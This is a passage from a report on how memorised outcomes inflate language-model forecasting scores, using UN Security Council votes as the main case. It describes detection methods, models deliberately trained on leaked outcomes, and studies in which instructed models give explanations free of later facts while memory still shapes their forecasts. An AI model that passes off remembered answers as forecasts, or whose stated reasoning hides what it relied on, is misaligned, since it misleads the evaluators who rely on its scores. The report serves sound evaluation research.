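Zhang and Stadie prove that this problem can't be solved with past scores alone. Call a model's average Brier score on votes before its cutoff its *measured error*. Its *honest error* is the score it would have had on the same votes using only legitimate information. Then:

inflation = honest error − measured error

The proof assumes only that memory doesn't make forecasts worse on average and has no effect on votes held after the cutoff. The effect of recency can take any form. Under these assumptions, the inflation could be anything from zero to 1 minus the measured error. Knowing the forecasts, outcomes, dates and difficulty of each question does not narrow this range.

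After the cutoff, nothing can leak, so the measured error equals the honest error, meaning the error the model would make without leakage. For votes before the cutoff, we can measure only the honest error minus the reduction from leakage. Suppose the measured error is 0.16. One analyst believes the model predicts this period well without remembering the results, so the inflation is zero. Another believes the honest error is 0.40 and that memory removed 0.24. Both explanations fit the same forecasts and scores, as does any honest error from 0.16 to 1, the worst possible Brier score, so the inflation can be anything from zero to 0.84. Adding a million votes would measure the 0.16 more precisely, but it wouldn't show which analyst is right.

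In practice, few people would take the top of that range seriously. If we assume that a model that hadn't seen the outcomes would do at least as well as always forecasting 50%, its error would be at most 0.25 and the inflation at most 0.09. But the scores don't establish that assumption, and it may be wrong, because an overconfident model can have an error above 0.25. The theorem also applies to accuracy and any other score with a fixed worst value, so switching to one of those doesn't avoid it.

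### How a little memory goes a long way

A model doesn't have to remember a result clearly to benefit from it. Zhang and Stadie describe partial memory with an *extraction weight*, w, which runs from 0 (no use of leaked information) to 1 (complete recall). The outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't:

forecast = (1 − w) × honest forecast + w × outcome

The forecast is then closer to the outcome than the honest forecast was, and only a fraction (1 − w) of the original distance remains. The Brier score squares that distance, so the remaining error is (1 − w)² times the honest error. Subtracting it from the honest error gives the error that memory removed:

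error removed = honest error × [1 − (1 − w)²] = honest error × w(2 − w)

Suppose a model with no memory of the outcome would give a veto a 20% chance, and the veto then happens. Its squared error is (0.2 − 1)², or 0.64. If memory of the outcome gets half the weight (w = 0.5), the forecast rises to 60% and the error falls by 75%, to (0.6 − 1)², or 0.16.

| Extraction weight | Forecast of the veto | Brier score | Share of the possible gain |
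|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 0.64 | 0% |
| 0.1 | 28% | 0.52 | 19% |
| 0.3 | 44% | 0.31 | 51% |
| 0.5 | 60% | 0.16 | 75% |
| 1 | 100% | 0 | 100% |

UNBench and UNSC-Bench require an answer rather than a probability, so the formula doesn't apply to them directly. Partial memory helps on these benchmarks when it changes a wrong answer to a right one. A model that predicts the outcome it rates as more likely would get this veto right once w passed 0.375.

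The formula also shows that leakage matters most on surprising, well-reported votes. Suppose a model that hasn't seen the result gives a routine mandate renewal a 2% chance of a veto, and nobody vetoes it. Its error is 0.0004, so remembering the result could barely improve its score. Remembering a surprising result would reduce the error much more, but the model can do this only if its training data covered the vote well enough for it to learn the result. Some vetoes are both surprising and well reported, and they are also the votes a government would most like to predict.

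How surprising a result is depends on what information the model is given. Diplomats who knew that China and Russia had twice broken silence over the Hormuz text would have expected trouble. A model that sees only the milder final draft has less reason to expect it, so memory of the result would improve its forecast more.

The formula assumes that memory always improves a forecast. But a model might confuse two drafts on the same conflict and recall the wrong result, which would make its forecast worse.

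### Looking for a jump at the cutoff

Since past scores aren't enough, an auditor needs other information, such as a known training cutoff. A model's legitimate knowledge should fade gradually as events get further from its training data, while its memory of outcomes stops at the cutoff. A sudden jump in the model's error at that date therefore measures the leakage near the cutoff. Economists call this method *regression discontinuity*.

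Comparing a model's scores on votes just before and just after its training cutoff needs the fewest assumptions, but it measures leakage only near the cutoff. Extending the result to older votes requires assuming a particular shape for the recency effect. The comparison also assumes that nothing else changes suddenly at the cutoff. In the Security Council, five of the ten elected members change every 1 January, so a model with a cutoff around New Year could show a jump in its voting score simply because it has to represent different states.

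The gap between scores before and after the cutoff can also be too small. Articles about the last votes before the cutoff may not have been online long enough to get into the training data. And when a permanent member announces its veto before the cutoff, a vote held just after the cutoff is already practically decided.

The auditor also has to know the model's training cutoff. In *LiveOption* (2026), a test of option trading, four of the eight models had no published cutoff. Even a published cutoff can mislead, because a model's knowledge may effectively end months earlier, as *FINCOSMOS* (2026) notes. Researchers can estimate the effective cutoff by asking the model about dated facts and finding the date after which its scores fall. *FinCutBench* (2026) has a set of financial questions for each month for this purpose.

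### Comparing with a clean model

The other option is to use a control model that can't have memorized any of the outcomes in the test. The auditor measures how much each model's error changes from before the cutoff to after it, then subtracts the control's change from the suspected model's. This method is called *difference-in-differences*.

Suppose the suspect model's error rises from 0.12 before the cutoff to 0.20 after it, an increase of 0.08, while the control's error rises from 0.19 to 0.22, an increase of 0.03. If the suspect model's error would also have risen by 0.03 without leakage, the remaining 0.05 is due to it, and the model's corrected error before the cutoff is 0.17 instead of 0.12.

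The control can score higher or lower than the suspect overall, because that difference cancels out, but without leakage both models' scores would have to change over time in the same way. An old, weak model may gain little from recency. If it were the control, the suspect's larger gain from recency would remain in the result and look like leakage. A control that gains more from recency than the suspect would hide real leakage.

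These requirements conflict. A model trained early enough not to have seen the votes may have a cutoff too long before them to benefit from recent information as the suspected model does. Zhang and Stadie recommend choosing an earlier model of similar ability and comparing the two models' trends over a period when neither could have memorized the outcomes. This comparison can reveal a poor match, but it can't prove that the models were well matched in the period when the suspected model could have memorized them.

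They also reworded questions and checked the forecasts for signs of partial memory. This can detect leakage but not measure how much there is. On real questions, the result depended on how they corrected for the model's overconfidence. Other researchers have tested models' memory more directly.

### Models with planted leakage

To test their methods, Zhang and Stadie created a known amount of leakage. They further trained two copies of an open Qwen3.5 model on about 95 million tokens of text, including news-style documents about forecasting questions. The first copy's documents stated the outcomes, which were removed from the second copy's otherwise identical documents. Both copies therefore gained equally recent knowledge, but only the first learned any outcomes. They randomly assigned each of the 988 questions 0, 1, 4, 16 or 64 documents.

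Scores were not inflated on questions with no documents. One document improved the Brier score by about 0.01, 16 by about 0.04 and 64 by 0.063. With 64 documents, the gain was 13 times as large on the hardest fifth of the questions as on the easiest fifth, which supports the prediction that leakage improves scores most where forecasts made without it are worst. The formula's predictions fell within the margin of error for seven of the ten groups the researchers checked. Its largest miss was on the hardest questions, where the gain was smaller than predicted because the model made less use of what it had read. The formula may therefore overstate the effect of memory on very surprising votes.

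The cutoff method also detected the planted leakage. It found a jump of 0.052 in the copy trained on the outcomes, compared with 0.012 in the other copy and −0.014 at a date where nothing had changed. But the true inflation averaged 0.024 per question, less than half the 0.052 estimate.

Much of the difference came from a general lean towards "no" rather than from remembering particular answers. The model learned this lean because 83% of the outcomes in the planted documents were "no". It did little harm to the model's scores before the cutoff, where most outcomes were "no" anyway, but lowered them afterwards, when "yes" was more common. A jump can therefore show that leaked text affected a model without showing how much it raised the scores on earlier questions. News about the Council could similarly teach a model to lean towards "yes", since most drafts that reach a vote pass.

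This experiment used one model and a light form of extra training. For evidence on training from scratch, Zhang and Stadie reanalysed results from Hubble, a set of models whose developers had deliberately mixed benchmark questions and answers into the training data. One copy of an item raised accuracy by about one percentage point, 16 copies by 21 points and 256 copies by 40 points. These gains came from leaking the test items themselves, and the items had no dates, so the Hubble results can't show how well the methods separate memory from recency.

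### Results on leading models

Zhang and Stadie then looked for jumps in four leading models of the time, using MiniMax-M3 and Claude Opus 4.7 for comparison. None of the four had a significant jump at its own cutoff. The estimates were −0.051 for GPT-5.4, −0.009 for DeepSeek-V3.1, 0.022 for Kimi K2.6 and 0.034 for GPT-5.5.

In a separate test, the researchers compared five models with GPT-5, which they had chosen as the control before looking at any results. They split the questions at July 2025. In the table, positive numbers suggest leakage, and the last column shows the smallest effect that the test had an 80% chance of detecting.

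| Model | Simple before/after gap | Gap after subtracting the control's | Smallest effect the test could reliably detect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 | 0.060 | 0.020 | 0.098 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 0.024 | −0.016 | 0.047 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.006 | −0.034 | 0.062 |
| GLM-4.7 | 0.009 | −0.031 | 0.052 |
| MiniMax-M3 | 0.039 | 0.000 | 0.046 |

None of the adjusted gaps is significantly above zero, but the choice of control affected the estimates. Using the much older GPT-3.5 Turbo instead of GPT-5 as the control raised the estimate for Qwen3.5 from 0.020 to 0.055.

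These null results don't rule out leakage. The planted documents raised scores by an average of 0.024, and even the most sensitive of these tests could easily have missed an effect that small. For Qwen3.5, questions from both before and after July 2025 may have leaked, because its developers give its cutoff only as 2026. If memory improved both sets of scores equally, comparing them wouldn't reveal it.

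GPT-5.5 was the only newer model with a positive result. ForecastBench keeps forecasts that earlier OpenAI models submitted before the outcomes were known, so those forecasts can't contain leakage. Compared with them, GPT-5.5 had a jump of 0.078 at its December 2025 cutoff, with a 95% interval of 0.057 to 0.124. This is fairly strong evidence of leakage, but only 60 of the questions came from before the cutoff, and the same method found a smaller jump of 0.030 at an April 2026 date with no cutoff. The earlier comparison had shown no significant jump for GPT-5.5. Zhang and Stadie think this is because the comparison models, which had January 2026 cutoffs, may have memorized the same outcomes.

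The method also detected contamination in dated programming problems, which earlier work had already documented. There was a jump of nine percentage points in GPT-4o's success rate at its October 2023 cutoff and one of 9.5 points in Claude 3.5 Sonnet's at its April 2024 cutoff, with no significant jumps at the other dates. GPT-4o is also the main model in UNBench, but a jump on programming problems doesn't show how much memory affected the model's answers about votes.

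Zhang and Stadie did not test UN votes, and the Security Council produces few of them. At the 2025 rate of 44 resolutions a year, the 90 days on each side of a cutoff would contain about 11 adopted texts and perhaps no vetoes. Each text has fifteen votes, but they aren't fifteen independent pieces of evidence, because an article that reports one member's vote usually gives the overall result too. This problem is greater in the General Assembly, where a model that has memorized one lopsided tally can get more than a hundred answers right.

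## Experiments that measure or remove memory of outcomes

The statistical methods for detecting leakage need many dated questions, and the Security Council doesn't vote often enough to supply them. A more direct approach is to ask a model how something turned out while withholding the information needed to work out the answer. If it does better than a model whose training data could not have included the outcome, it probably learned something about the outcome in training.

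### Questions that give only a date

Arunkumar, Gangadharan and Senthilkumar (2026), in *Reading or Remembering?*, tried this on texts from the US Federal Reserve, whose interest-rate committee publishes a statement after each meeting and minutes some weeks later. Economists use language models on these texts to help estimate growth and inflation. A model given a statement from 2021 may have been trained on text reporting that inflation rose in 2022.

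The researchers collected 429 documents from 2000 to 2026 but left them out of their main memory test. In that test, they asked models whether the first official estimate of US growth for a given quarter between 2000 and 2024 was above or below 2% a year. They put the same 100 questions to seven modern open models and to ChronoGPT, a family of small models with a version for each year from 1999 to 2024. Each version's training text stops at the end of its year. For each question, the researchers used the ChronoGPT version from the year before the estimate came out, so that version had no memory of the answer.

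They scored the answers with *AUC* (area under the curve, but a different curve from the PR AUC in UNBench). For a pair of quarters, one with growth above 2% and one with growth below it, AUC is the probability that the model rates "above" as more likely for the first than for the second. A perfect model scores 1, and random answers score 0.5 on average.

| Model | Could it have seen the outcomes? | AUC |
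|---|---|---|
| Simple rule using only earlier data | No | 0.45 |
| ChronoGPT, version from the year before | No | 0.48 |
| ChronoGPT, 2011 version | 47 of 100 | 0.64 |
| ChronoGPT, 2024 version | 99 of 100 | 0.64 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | Most or all | 0.66 |
| Six other modern models | Most or all | 0.75 to 0.83 |

Arunkumar and colleagues conclude that models whose training data cannot include the outcomes can reach an AUC of about 0.64, so 0.5 is the wrong baseline. The figure needs some care because the 2011 version's training data could have included 47 of the outcomes. On the 53 outcomes it could not have included, that version scored 0.59. But the 2015 and 2019 versions scored 0.66 and 0.70 on the quarters after their cutoffs, so the conclusion holds, although these scores come from only 37 and 21 questions.

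A model can have an AUC above 0.5 without remembering outcomes, because outcomes cluster in time. Suppose the Council votes on ten drafts in a calm period, with one veto, and on ten in a tense period, with four vetoes. A model that remembers none of these votes but rates every draft from the tense period as riskier would have an AUC of 0.70.

Six of the seven modern models did significantly better than the memory-free versions of ChronoGPT, even after a correction for seven comparisons. They seem to remember which years had strong growth. The study could not show that they remember individual quarters, because few years contained a mix of strong and weak ones. It also could not separate the effect of memory from that of model size. The 2024 version of ChronoGPT is small, but its training data could have included nearly all the outcomes, and none of the modern models was significantly better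 than it after the same correction. The modern models date from 2024 and have at most 14 billion parameters, so today's leading models may remember much more.

A second set of questions shows that a baseline of 0.5 can be misleading. The researchers told the models that the Fed had changed its interest rate on a certain date and asked whether the rate went up or down. DatedGPT, another family of models with yearly cutoffs, scored 0.79 on 31 changes that it could not have known about, and the researchers don't know how. The modern models scored between 0.64 and 0.95. Most of those scores would have looked like strong evidence of memory if compared with 0.5, but Arunkumar and colleagues drew no conclusion from them.

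### Why seeing a text is hard to detect

A *membership test* estimates whether a particular text was in a model's training data. One common version, Min-K%, uses the 20% of words in the text to which the model assigned the lowest probability. If even these probabilities are fairly high, that counts as evidence that the model was trained on the text.

Arunkumar and colleagues could check the test on OLMo-2 because its training data can be searched. They searched it for 14-word passages from the Fed documents. Of the documents with a passage distinctive enough to search for, they found 68% of those released up to 2021 and none released from 2023 onwards. The latest document they found dates from November 2022, a year before the model's stated cutoff.

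The membership test's AUC of 0.77 for the smaller OLMo-2 model mostly reflected the age and type of the documents. Nearly all the policy statements up to 2022 were in the collection, compared with 38% of the minutes, and the two types differ in style. Among documents of the same type and year, the AUC fell to 0.54, which is not significantly better than chance.

UN texts would probably cause the same problem for membership tests. Resolutions on one subject repeat whole paragraphs from year to year, so a model may predict the wording of a new draft well because it was trained on earlier ones. Even a reliable membership test would show only that the draft was in the training data, not that the model had learned how member states voted.

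### Memory and its effect on a forecast

A model can remember an outcome without using it in a forecast. To measure how much memory affects forecasts, Arunkumar and colleagues added each model's reading of the latest Federal Reserve document to a statistical estimate of current growth. They did this for 150 dates between 2012 and 2024. With models whose training data could have included the outcomes, the errors ranged from 3.4% smaller to 0.9% larger than with the memory-free versions.

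The test could reliably detect only differences of about 9% to 13%, so these results don't show whether memory helped. Leaving out 2020 or 2021 reversed the direction of several of them. The underlying growth estimate was also no better than the average of past growth, so it was a poor base for measuring small improvements.

Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts*, had far more data. They gave Llama 3.3 70B a company's name, its stock-market symbol and a date, and asked whether the share price went up or down that day. The model could also answer "unknown". The researchers added together the probabilities it gave to the other two answers:

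recall score = P("up") + P("down")

A score near 1 means the model gives a definite answer, and a score near 0 means it gives none. In July 2020 Kodak announced a government loan to make drug ingredients, and its shares rose as much as 318% the next day. The model, given only the company and that date, assigned "up" a probability of about 0.9999.

Gao and colleagues matched this question to 91,357 news headlines from 2012 to 2023. The recall score was at least 0.95 in about 23% of cases, and the model put almost all the probability on "unknown" in about 42%. The average score was highest in 2020, a year of heavy market coverage. For 2024, after the model's December 2023 cutoff, none of the 7,806 scores exceeded 0.0001. This drop is strong evidence that the score reflects the model's training data rather than guessing.

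They then showed the model the headlines and asked whether each was good, neutral or bad for the share price. Each step up this scale went with a next-day return 0.14 percentage points higher when the recall score was 0, and 0.30 points higher when it was 1. A one-standard-deviation rise in the recall score strengthened the link between the model's answer and the return by 32% of its average size. In a second test, which predicted companies' investment from 106,994 earnings calls, the figure was 12%.

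Memory is a likely reason for this pattern, but the days a model remembers best are also days of heavy news coverage, when headlines may be more informative. Gao and colleagues found no significant effect of the recall score after the cutoff. This result can't separate the two explanations, because recall scores after the cutoff were all close to zero, so there were no high scores to compare with low ones.

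Allowing models to answer "unknown" may also hide weaker memories. In *Marginal Fidelity Does Not Establish User Simulation in Demographic Synthetic Survey Panels* (2026), three models were asked to recall published survey figures and declined all 180 times when "unknown" was allowed. When two of them had to give their best recollection, their average errors were 7.1 and 7.3 points, compared with 7.7 and 8.8 for their ordinary estimates. The paper treats the smaller errors as a possible sign of weak memory.

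### Dating each reason a model gives

*All Leaks Count, Some Count More* checks a model's written reasoning for information from after the as-of date. A program splits the explanation of a forecast into single claims and finds when each one first became public. It also reruns the model with different subsets of the claims to estimate each claim's influence on the forecast, called its *Shapley value*. The leakage rate is the share of the total influence that comes from claims not yet public on the as-of date.

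Suppose the explanation for a model's Hormuz forecast as of 6 April 2026 contains three claims: that China and Russia had broken silence twice, that the text no longer authorised force, and that Pakistan abstained. If the claims' influences on the forecast are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 respectively, the leakage rate is 20%, because only the abstention was still unknown on that date.

The experiment tested three models on 2,769 forecasting questions. All the models had cutoffs after the outcomes of 1,942 questions and before those of the other 827. The table gives the range of leakage rates across the models.

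| Method | Outcome before the cutoff | Outcome after the cutoff |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction to respect the as-of date | 1.0% to 5.2% | 0.2% to 0.6% |
| Web search with a date filter | 4.7% to 13.1% | 16.7% to 18.5% |
| Search, with a check on every claim | 0.8% to 1.8% | 2.7% to 4.2% |

The last method, TimeSPEC, rejects claims that are too recent, searches for replacements and bases the final forecast only on claims that pass. On the older questions, it lowered accuracy (1 minus the Brier score) by 0.3 to 1.5 percentage points compared with unchecked search. TimeSPEC also adds many searches and model runs.

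TimeSPEC barely changed the score for predicting US Supreme Court rulings, which was 0.818 compared with 0.815 for a plain instruction. But the score for ranking shares over the first months of the pandemic fell from 0.704 to 0.613. The paper argues that the higher score did not reflect genuine forecasting skill, because nobody could have foreseen the pandemic on the as-of date, 1 December 2019.

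This method can check only what a model writes. If a model remembers that a draft failed but attributes its forecast to the general state of relations between the major powers, every claim in its explanation passes the check. The low rates in the table are therefore a minimum, and an experiment on instructed forgetting suggests that much more leakage can go undetected.

### Telling a model to ignore what it knows

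Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Simulated Ignorance Fails*, gave nine models 477 questions from Metaculus and told them to use only knowledge from before 1 January 2023. The outcomes of 201 questions were known before any model's cutoff, and the outcomes of the other 276 became known only after every cutoff. If the models could follow the instruction, they should have scored about the same on both groups.

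Without the instruction, the models did much better on the older questions. The instruction closed 48% of that gap, leaving about 0.07 on the Brier score. It closed 91% of the gap on business questions but only 33% on politics and geopolitics, the subjects closest to Council votes. Li and colleagues suggest that memory of heavily reported events is harder to suppress.

Difficulty doesn't explain the gap, because early forecasts by Metaculus users scored about the same on both groups (0.232 and 0.243). Some of the gap may come from memory of events that led up to an outcome rather than of the outcome itself, though the instruction was supposed to exclude both.

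Asking the models to write out their reasoning made little difference once they had the instruction. More than 98% of the explanations contained no visible reference to later events. The three models trained to reason at length made the fewest such references, yet they had a larger remaining gap than the other six (0.097 compared with 0.067). When asked whether Russia and Ukraine would reach a lasting ceasefire by the start of 2024, a Gemini model wrote that a rough starting point might be 10% to 20%, then forecast 4%. Its explanation doesn't show whether the lower figure came from sound judgment or memory.

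Telling a model not to use its knowledge of later events is easy, but it can make a backtest look much less affected by leakage than it is. A researcher who checks the model's explanations and finds no mention of later events may trust the result even more.

### Hiding names

Another remedy is to remove the names and references that let a model recognise an event. Demir (2026), in *Commit or Abstain?*, tested this with passages from US court opinions. Each passage cites an earlier case, and the model must pick which of five statements describes what the court decided in that case. When the strongest models saw only the citation, they were right about three-quarters of the time, compared with one-fifth for guessing. Yet hiding the names and citations in the full passages lowered accuracy by only 0.5 to 5.7 points.

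Demir concludes that the models know much of the case law but don't depend on it for this task. The passage may well contain enough information to answer the question, but it may also be distinctive enough to identify the case without any names, as the details of a trade dispute probably were in TradeVerse. Demir acknowledges that the models may have seen the passages in training. A small drop therefore doesn't rule out the use of memory.

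A large drop would be hard to interpret too, because names also give a model information it can legitimately use. Leaving in "Iran" and "the Strait of Hormuz" lets the model recognise the vote, but without them it would struggle to work out why China and Russia might object to the draft. Names can also distract a model. Arunkumar and colleagues cite a finance experiment in which trading results improved when the researchers hid the names in headlines, even for a period covered by the model's training data.

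### Training only on text from the period

The most thorough remedy is to train a model only on text written before the outcomes. For *A Language Model from 1913*, Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) trained TypewriterLM, a 7.24-billion-parameter model, on 54 billion tokens of English text from 1700 to 1913. To keep out modern knowledge when teaching it to follow instructions, they built the example answers from words in historical documents.

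The drawback is that TypewriterLM is much weaker than modern models. On a school science test with mostly four-option questions, it scored 27.9%, compared with 51.6% for Qwen3-4B, a smaller modern model. Modern wording puts models trained on old text at a disadvantage, but TypewriterLM also did poorly on questions about its own period. The better of its two instruction-trained versions gave the right year and correct details for only 6.2% of the historical events before its cutoff. Talkie-1930, a 13-billion-parameter model trained on text up to 1930, scored 34.5%.

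Some later knowledge still got into the models. Under a looser standard that didn't require the right year, the same version of TypewriterLM showed knowledge of 0.6% of events after 1913, and Talkie-1930 showed knowledge of 0.9% of events after 1930. Luo and colleagues traced two of TypewriterLM's leaks, including one about the US Civil Rights Act of 1964, to long-running publications. The library catalogue listed these under the year they began, so later volumes passed the date filter. UN yearbooks and running lists of vetoes could pass the filter in the same way.

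A model with a 1913 training cutoff has no information about the United Nations, so models with yearly cutoffs, such as ChronoGPT and DatedGPT, would suit Council votes better. But they have only about 1.3 to 1.6 billion parameters, and a Llama model of roughly that size did no better on UNBench's voting test than always voting in favour. If a model with no memory of the outcomes did badly when given full drafts, the reason might be poor reading comprehension. These models are therefore more useful as baselines for short questions. They also lack up to a year of news from before each vote, which a diplomat would have known.

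### An audit for Council votes

An audit could combine these methods, starting with questions that give the date and subject but not the draft. For example, an auditor could state that the Council voted on shipping in the Strait of Hormuz on 7 April 2026, then ask whether it adopted the text and how China voted. Auditors should ask each question with and without "unknown" as an option. They should also include votes from after the model's cutoff, to measure how often it guesses when the answer can't be in its training data. Some models guess often. When none of Demir's listed statements was correct, the six ordinary language models still picked one 38% to 86% of the time.

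A draft's subject alone reveals a lot about its outcome, since anyone who followed the Council in the 2010s would expect a Russian veto on many drafts about Syria. Auditors should therefore ask the same questions of models with training cutoffs before each vote, which have no memory of the outcome, and compare votes on the same subject in the same year where possible. The sample also has to be large. With 50 vetoed and 50 adopted drafts, the 95% confidence interval around an AUC of 0.70 would run from about 0.60 to 0.80, even if the votes were independent.

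Next, the model predicts the votes from the full drafts. Auditors compare its accuracy on the votes it recalled without the draft with its accuracy on the rest. Higher accuracy on the recalled votes is a warning sign that the model is relying on memory, but well-known votes may also be easier to predict.

Altered drafts help separate these explanations. In one version, a specialist edits a decisive clause to change a member's expected vote, for example by adding an authorisation of force to a text that Russia supported. Another version contains an edit of similar length that should not affect the vote. Choosing the decisive clause is difficult. China and Russia vetoed Bahrain's Hormuz draft even though Bahrain had removed the authorisation of force before the vote. Several specialists should therefore agree on the expected vote before anyone runs the model. They should also make the same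 kinds of changes to newly written drafts, which cannot be in the model's training data.

Suppose the model changes its vote as expected on 28 of 40 new drafts but on only 12 of 40 famous ones, a difference of 40 percentage points (95% interval about 20 to 60). The model can evidently understand such clauses, so memory of the recorded votes is a likely reason for its failures on the famous drafts.

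| Result | Likely meaning | Other possible explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Beats memory-free models without the draft | It learned outcomes in training | A larger model knows more about how states usually vote |
| Does no better than memory-free models without the draft | The audit found no memory | The memory is weak, or there were too few votes |
| With the draft, scores higher on votes it recalled | Memory raises its voting score | Well-known votes are easier to predict |
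| Follows decisive changes in new drafts but not in famous ones | Memory outweighs the text | The famous drafts are longer or harder |
| Follows decisive changes in both and ignores harmless edits | It uses the text | It may still remember the original votes |
| Changes its vote after harmless edits | Its answers are unstable | The edits were not harmless |

None of the UN voting studies described earlier combines these tests, but existing work offers starting points. Choi and colleagues falsely told models that a permanent member had vetoed an adopted resolution, which changes the reported outcome but not the text. Kreutner and colleagues reversed the arguments in speeches from European Parliament debates. When models voted on 47 proposals without a persona, this cut the number of votes in favour from 43 to 32 for the larger Llama model and from 46 to 38 for the smaller one. The speeches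 therefore had some influence, but reversing a whole debate is a much bigger change than altering one clause.

Chupilkin's General Assembly prompts already include each resolution's title and date. Removing the text and document symbol, and asking how a named state voted, would turn them into date-and-subject questions. The 5,555 resolutions have 841,403 recorded votes, far more than are available for the Council. But the Assembly has no veto and adopted all of these resolutions, so the results would measure a model's memory of states' positions, not of which Council drafts failed.

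## Forecasts made before the vote takes place

If a researcher saves a model's forecast on 6 April and the Council votes on 7 April, neither the training data nor a web search can contain the result. The researcher therefore doesn't need to estimate leakage or find a model of similar ability that wasn't trained on the results, as an audit of past votes would require.

Waiting for votes is slow, so researchers often use events from after a model's stated training cutoff. This is less safe, because a model can know about events after that date. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, by Paleka and colleagues, describes a test of a version of GPT-4o with a stated cutoff of October 2023. Asked when Joe Biden had met Xi Jinping that year, the model said it knew of no meeting. When told that its cutoff was November, it gave the correct date, 15 November. It may have guessed, because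 newspapers were already discussing a visit in October. The paper still recommends leaving a gap of a few months after the stated cutoff, or using only events from after the model's release. Even the release date isn't a firm limit if the developer later edits the hidden instructions that come with every conversation. Claude's hidden instructions reportedly mentioned Donald Trump's inauguration in January 2025, although the model's training cutoff was November 2024.

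### What to fix in advance

A researcher who saves forecasts from ten prompts before a vote, then reports only the most successful one afterwards, will overstate the model's ability, even though no run had access to the result. Researchers therefore have to settle the whole procedure, including the choice of prompt, before the vote.

| What to fix | Example for the Hormuz draft | Risk if left open |
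|---|---|---|
| Model version | Exact version and settings, with the average of five runs | The developer updates the model, or the researcher picks the best run |
| Prompt | Full wording, including any role | The researcher keeps the wording that worked |
| Information | The sixth revision and web pages up to noon on 6 April | One model sees an announced veto and another doesn't |
| Scoring rule | Brier score for adoption | The researcher reports whichever score looks best |
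| Question list | Every draft put in blue during 2026 | Awkward cases disappear |

Small details of the prompt can affect a forecast. Metaculus runs many models on one published prompt, which contains the question, the conditions for each answer, a summary of recent news and the date. It also includes the advice that good forecasters put extra weight on the status quo. That advice is ambiguous for a peacekeeping mandate. Another renewal of the 35-year-old Western Sahara mission might have looked like the status quo in October 2026, but a mandate expires if the Council does nothing. According to Lederer, the mission's mandate was due to end the day after both drafts failed.

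The question list has to cover drafts that never reach a vote. In early May 2026, a draft on clearing mines from the Strait of Hormuz was in blue and apparently had 138 co-sponsors. Bahrain and the United States, which wrote the draft, never put it to a vote because China and Russia had concerns and would probably have vetoed it, according to Security Council Report's *August 2026 Monthly Forecast* (2026). Nobody can score a forecast of China's vote on that draft, but they can score a forecast of whether the Council would adopt it by the end of May.

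A benchmark also needs a rule for when forecasts are made. A text usually goes to a vote within 24 hours of going into blue, so a forecast based on the final wording comes too late to help negotiators much. An earlier forecast would be more useful, but the text may still change. One solution is to save a forecast at each stage and score each stage's forecasts separately.

### Questions that give away their answers

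Even a question written before the event can reveal its answer in a backtest. Paleka and colleagues give the example of a 2021 question about whether Queen Elizabeth would live to be 100, an age she would have reached in 2026. A model tested in 2025 and given that date can infer that the answer is "no", because a "yes" could not yet be confirmed. Similarly, if a time traveller from 2035 already knows whether humans will find alien life before 2040, the answer must be "yes".

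Some real question sets give away answers through the questions they include. One dataset included only questions settled by January 2024, among them whether Sudan would have a civil war before 2036. A "no" could not have been confirmed by January 2024, so the question's inclusion revealed that the answer was "yes". At least 3.8% of the questions in that dataset, and at least 10% in another, had this problem. Testers can avoid it by using only questions for which every possible answer could have been confirmed by the test date.

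Questions written after the event have a different flaw. Their details can reveal the answer, because news reports mostly cover things that happened. One set generated from news articles asked whether someone would find a body in a trash can on a particular block of a Detroit street in early November 2024. Nobody would have thought to ask that beforehand. Paleka and colleagues estimate that more than 90% of the set was too specific in this way, though they call the judgment subjective. Simple classifiers could use such clues to answer over 80% of the set's yes-or-no questions correctly.

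The ranking of search results can also reveal later events, even if no page is misdated. A search for "wuhan" limited to pages from before December 2018 gave prominence to the city's virology institute, which became widely known only during the pandemic. The search engine had ranked the results using information from after that date. Live forecasts avoid this problem because the ranking can't reflect events that haven't happened.

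A live test can still misrepresent forecasting skill. A model with web access may find a prediction market's current price and copy it. The questions may also cover a narrow range of subjects. Paleka and colleagues examined 6,402 questions from ForecastBench and found that about half came from a single database of armed conflicts and followed a few fixed templates. Doing well on those conflict questions doesn't show that a model can judge a negotiation.

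### Leading models and expert forecasters

On the main live tests, the best AI systems are now about as accurate as expert human forecasters. ForecastBench compares them with *superforecasters*, people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters by July 2026. The leading system, from Cassi AI, also ranked above them on questions taken from prediction markets, which often concern one-off events. In an earlier report from the institute, *How well can large language models predict the future?*, GPT-4.5 trailed superforecasters with a Brier score of 0.101 to their 0.081, and parity was projected for late 2026.

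The human forecasts in this comparison date from 2024, so the humans and the AI systems answered different questions, and the institute adjusts statistically for differences in difficulty. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that improving AI systems are being compared with a fixed human score. Good Judgment sells human forecasts, so it has an interest in the result, but the institute acknowledges the weakness and planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026. A participant quoted in Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* points out that if enough systems are tested, one will pass the human score by chance.

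Metaculus provides a better comparison because its professionals and AI systems answer the same questions in the same season, and the AI systems can't see the professionals' forecasts. In summer 2026, a team of ten professionals beat a team of the ten best AI systems by 0.26 points per question, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.935; Wilson, 2026, *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*). The professionals' lead had been 20.03 points in the second quarter of 2025 and 1.25 in spring 2026. Individually, four of the ten professionals still beat every AI system.

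The spring comparison used 99 questions, and its 95% interval ran from an AI deficit of 4.87 points to an AI lead of 2.37. These results don't prove that the two teams are equal, but the interval excludes a gap close to the size of the one a year earlier.

Most of the leading forecasting systems are specialised and combine several models with their own search and checking steps. Alexander (2026) estimates in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that general models such as ChatGPT and Claude are about six months behind. A UN vote benchmark that gives one model a draft and a short prompt may therefore underestimate what current AI can do with more information.

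### Live questions about the UN

Questions about UN decisions appear on forecasting platforms from time to time, but no live benchmark seems to follow votes in the Council or the General Assembly systematically. The isolated examples are mostly easy:

- In the RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will the United Nations Security Council adopt a resolution*, the crowd gave a 3% chance of a resolution on the conflict in Sudan by 1 May 2026. The Council adopted none.
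- In Metaculus' *Will the UN Security Council adopt a resolution*, the crowd gave a 1% chance of one on Nagorno-Karabakh before October 2023. Again there was none.
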